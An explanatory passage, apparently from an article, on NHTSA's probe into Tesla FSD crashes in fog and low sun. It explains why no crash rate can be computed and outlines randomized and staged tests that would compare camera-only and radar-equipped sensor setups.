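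The nine crashes in EA26002 don't give a crash rate either, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many kilometres its cars have driven with FSD in fog or facing a low sun, and NHTSA suspects the count of crashes is incomplete. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility.

A good comparison would change only the sensors. One could fit a few thousand identical cars with cameras and a modern radar, randomly choose half of them to use the radar, and give both groups equally well-developed software. Crashes would be too rare to give a quick answer. If radar halved the rate of crashes in poor visibility, the study would need around 70 such crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

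Staged tests would be quicker. The same car could approach dummy vehicles and pedestrians at known positions in fog, dust and low sun, once with each set of sensors. Testers could record the detection distance, the false alarms and the time of the warning. Each set of sensors would need its own trained network, because a network trained with radar may fail when the radar is unplugged. The positions of the dummies would need to be known independently of the lidar, because using it to establish them would favour whichever system had a lidar.

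Tesla may already have some useful data, because in the spring of 2021 it built nearly identical cars with and without radar. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for any validation in poor visibility from before or after the change, and for any comparisons between configurations. Tesla had until 23 September to supply them.
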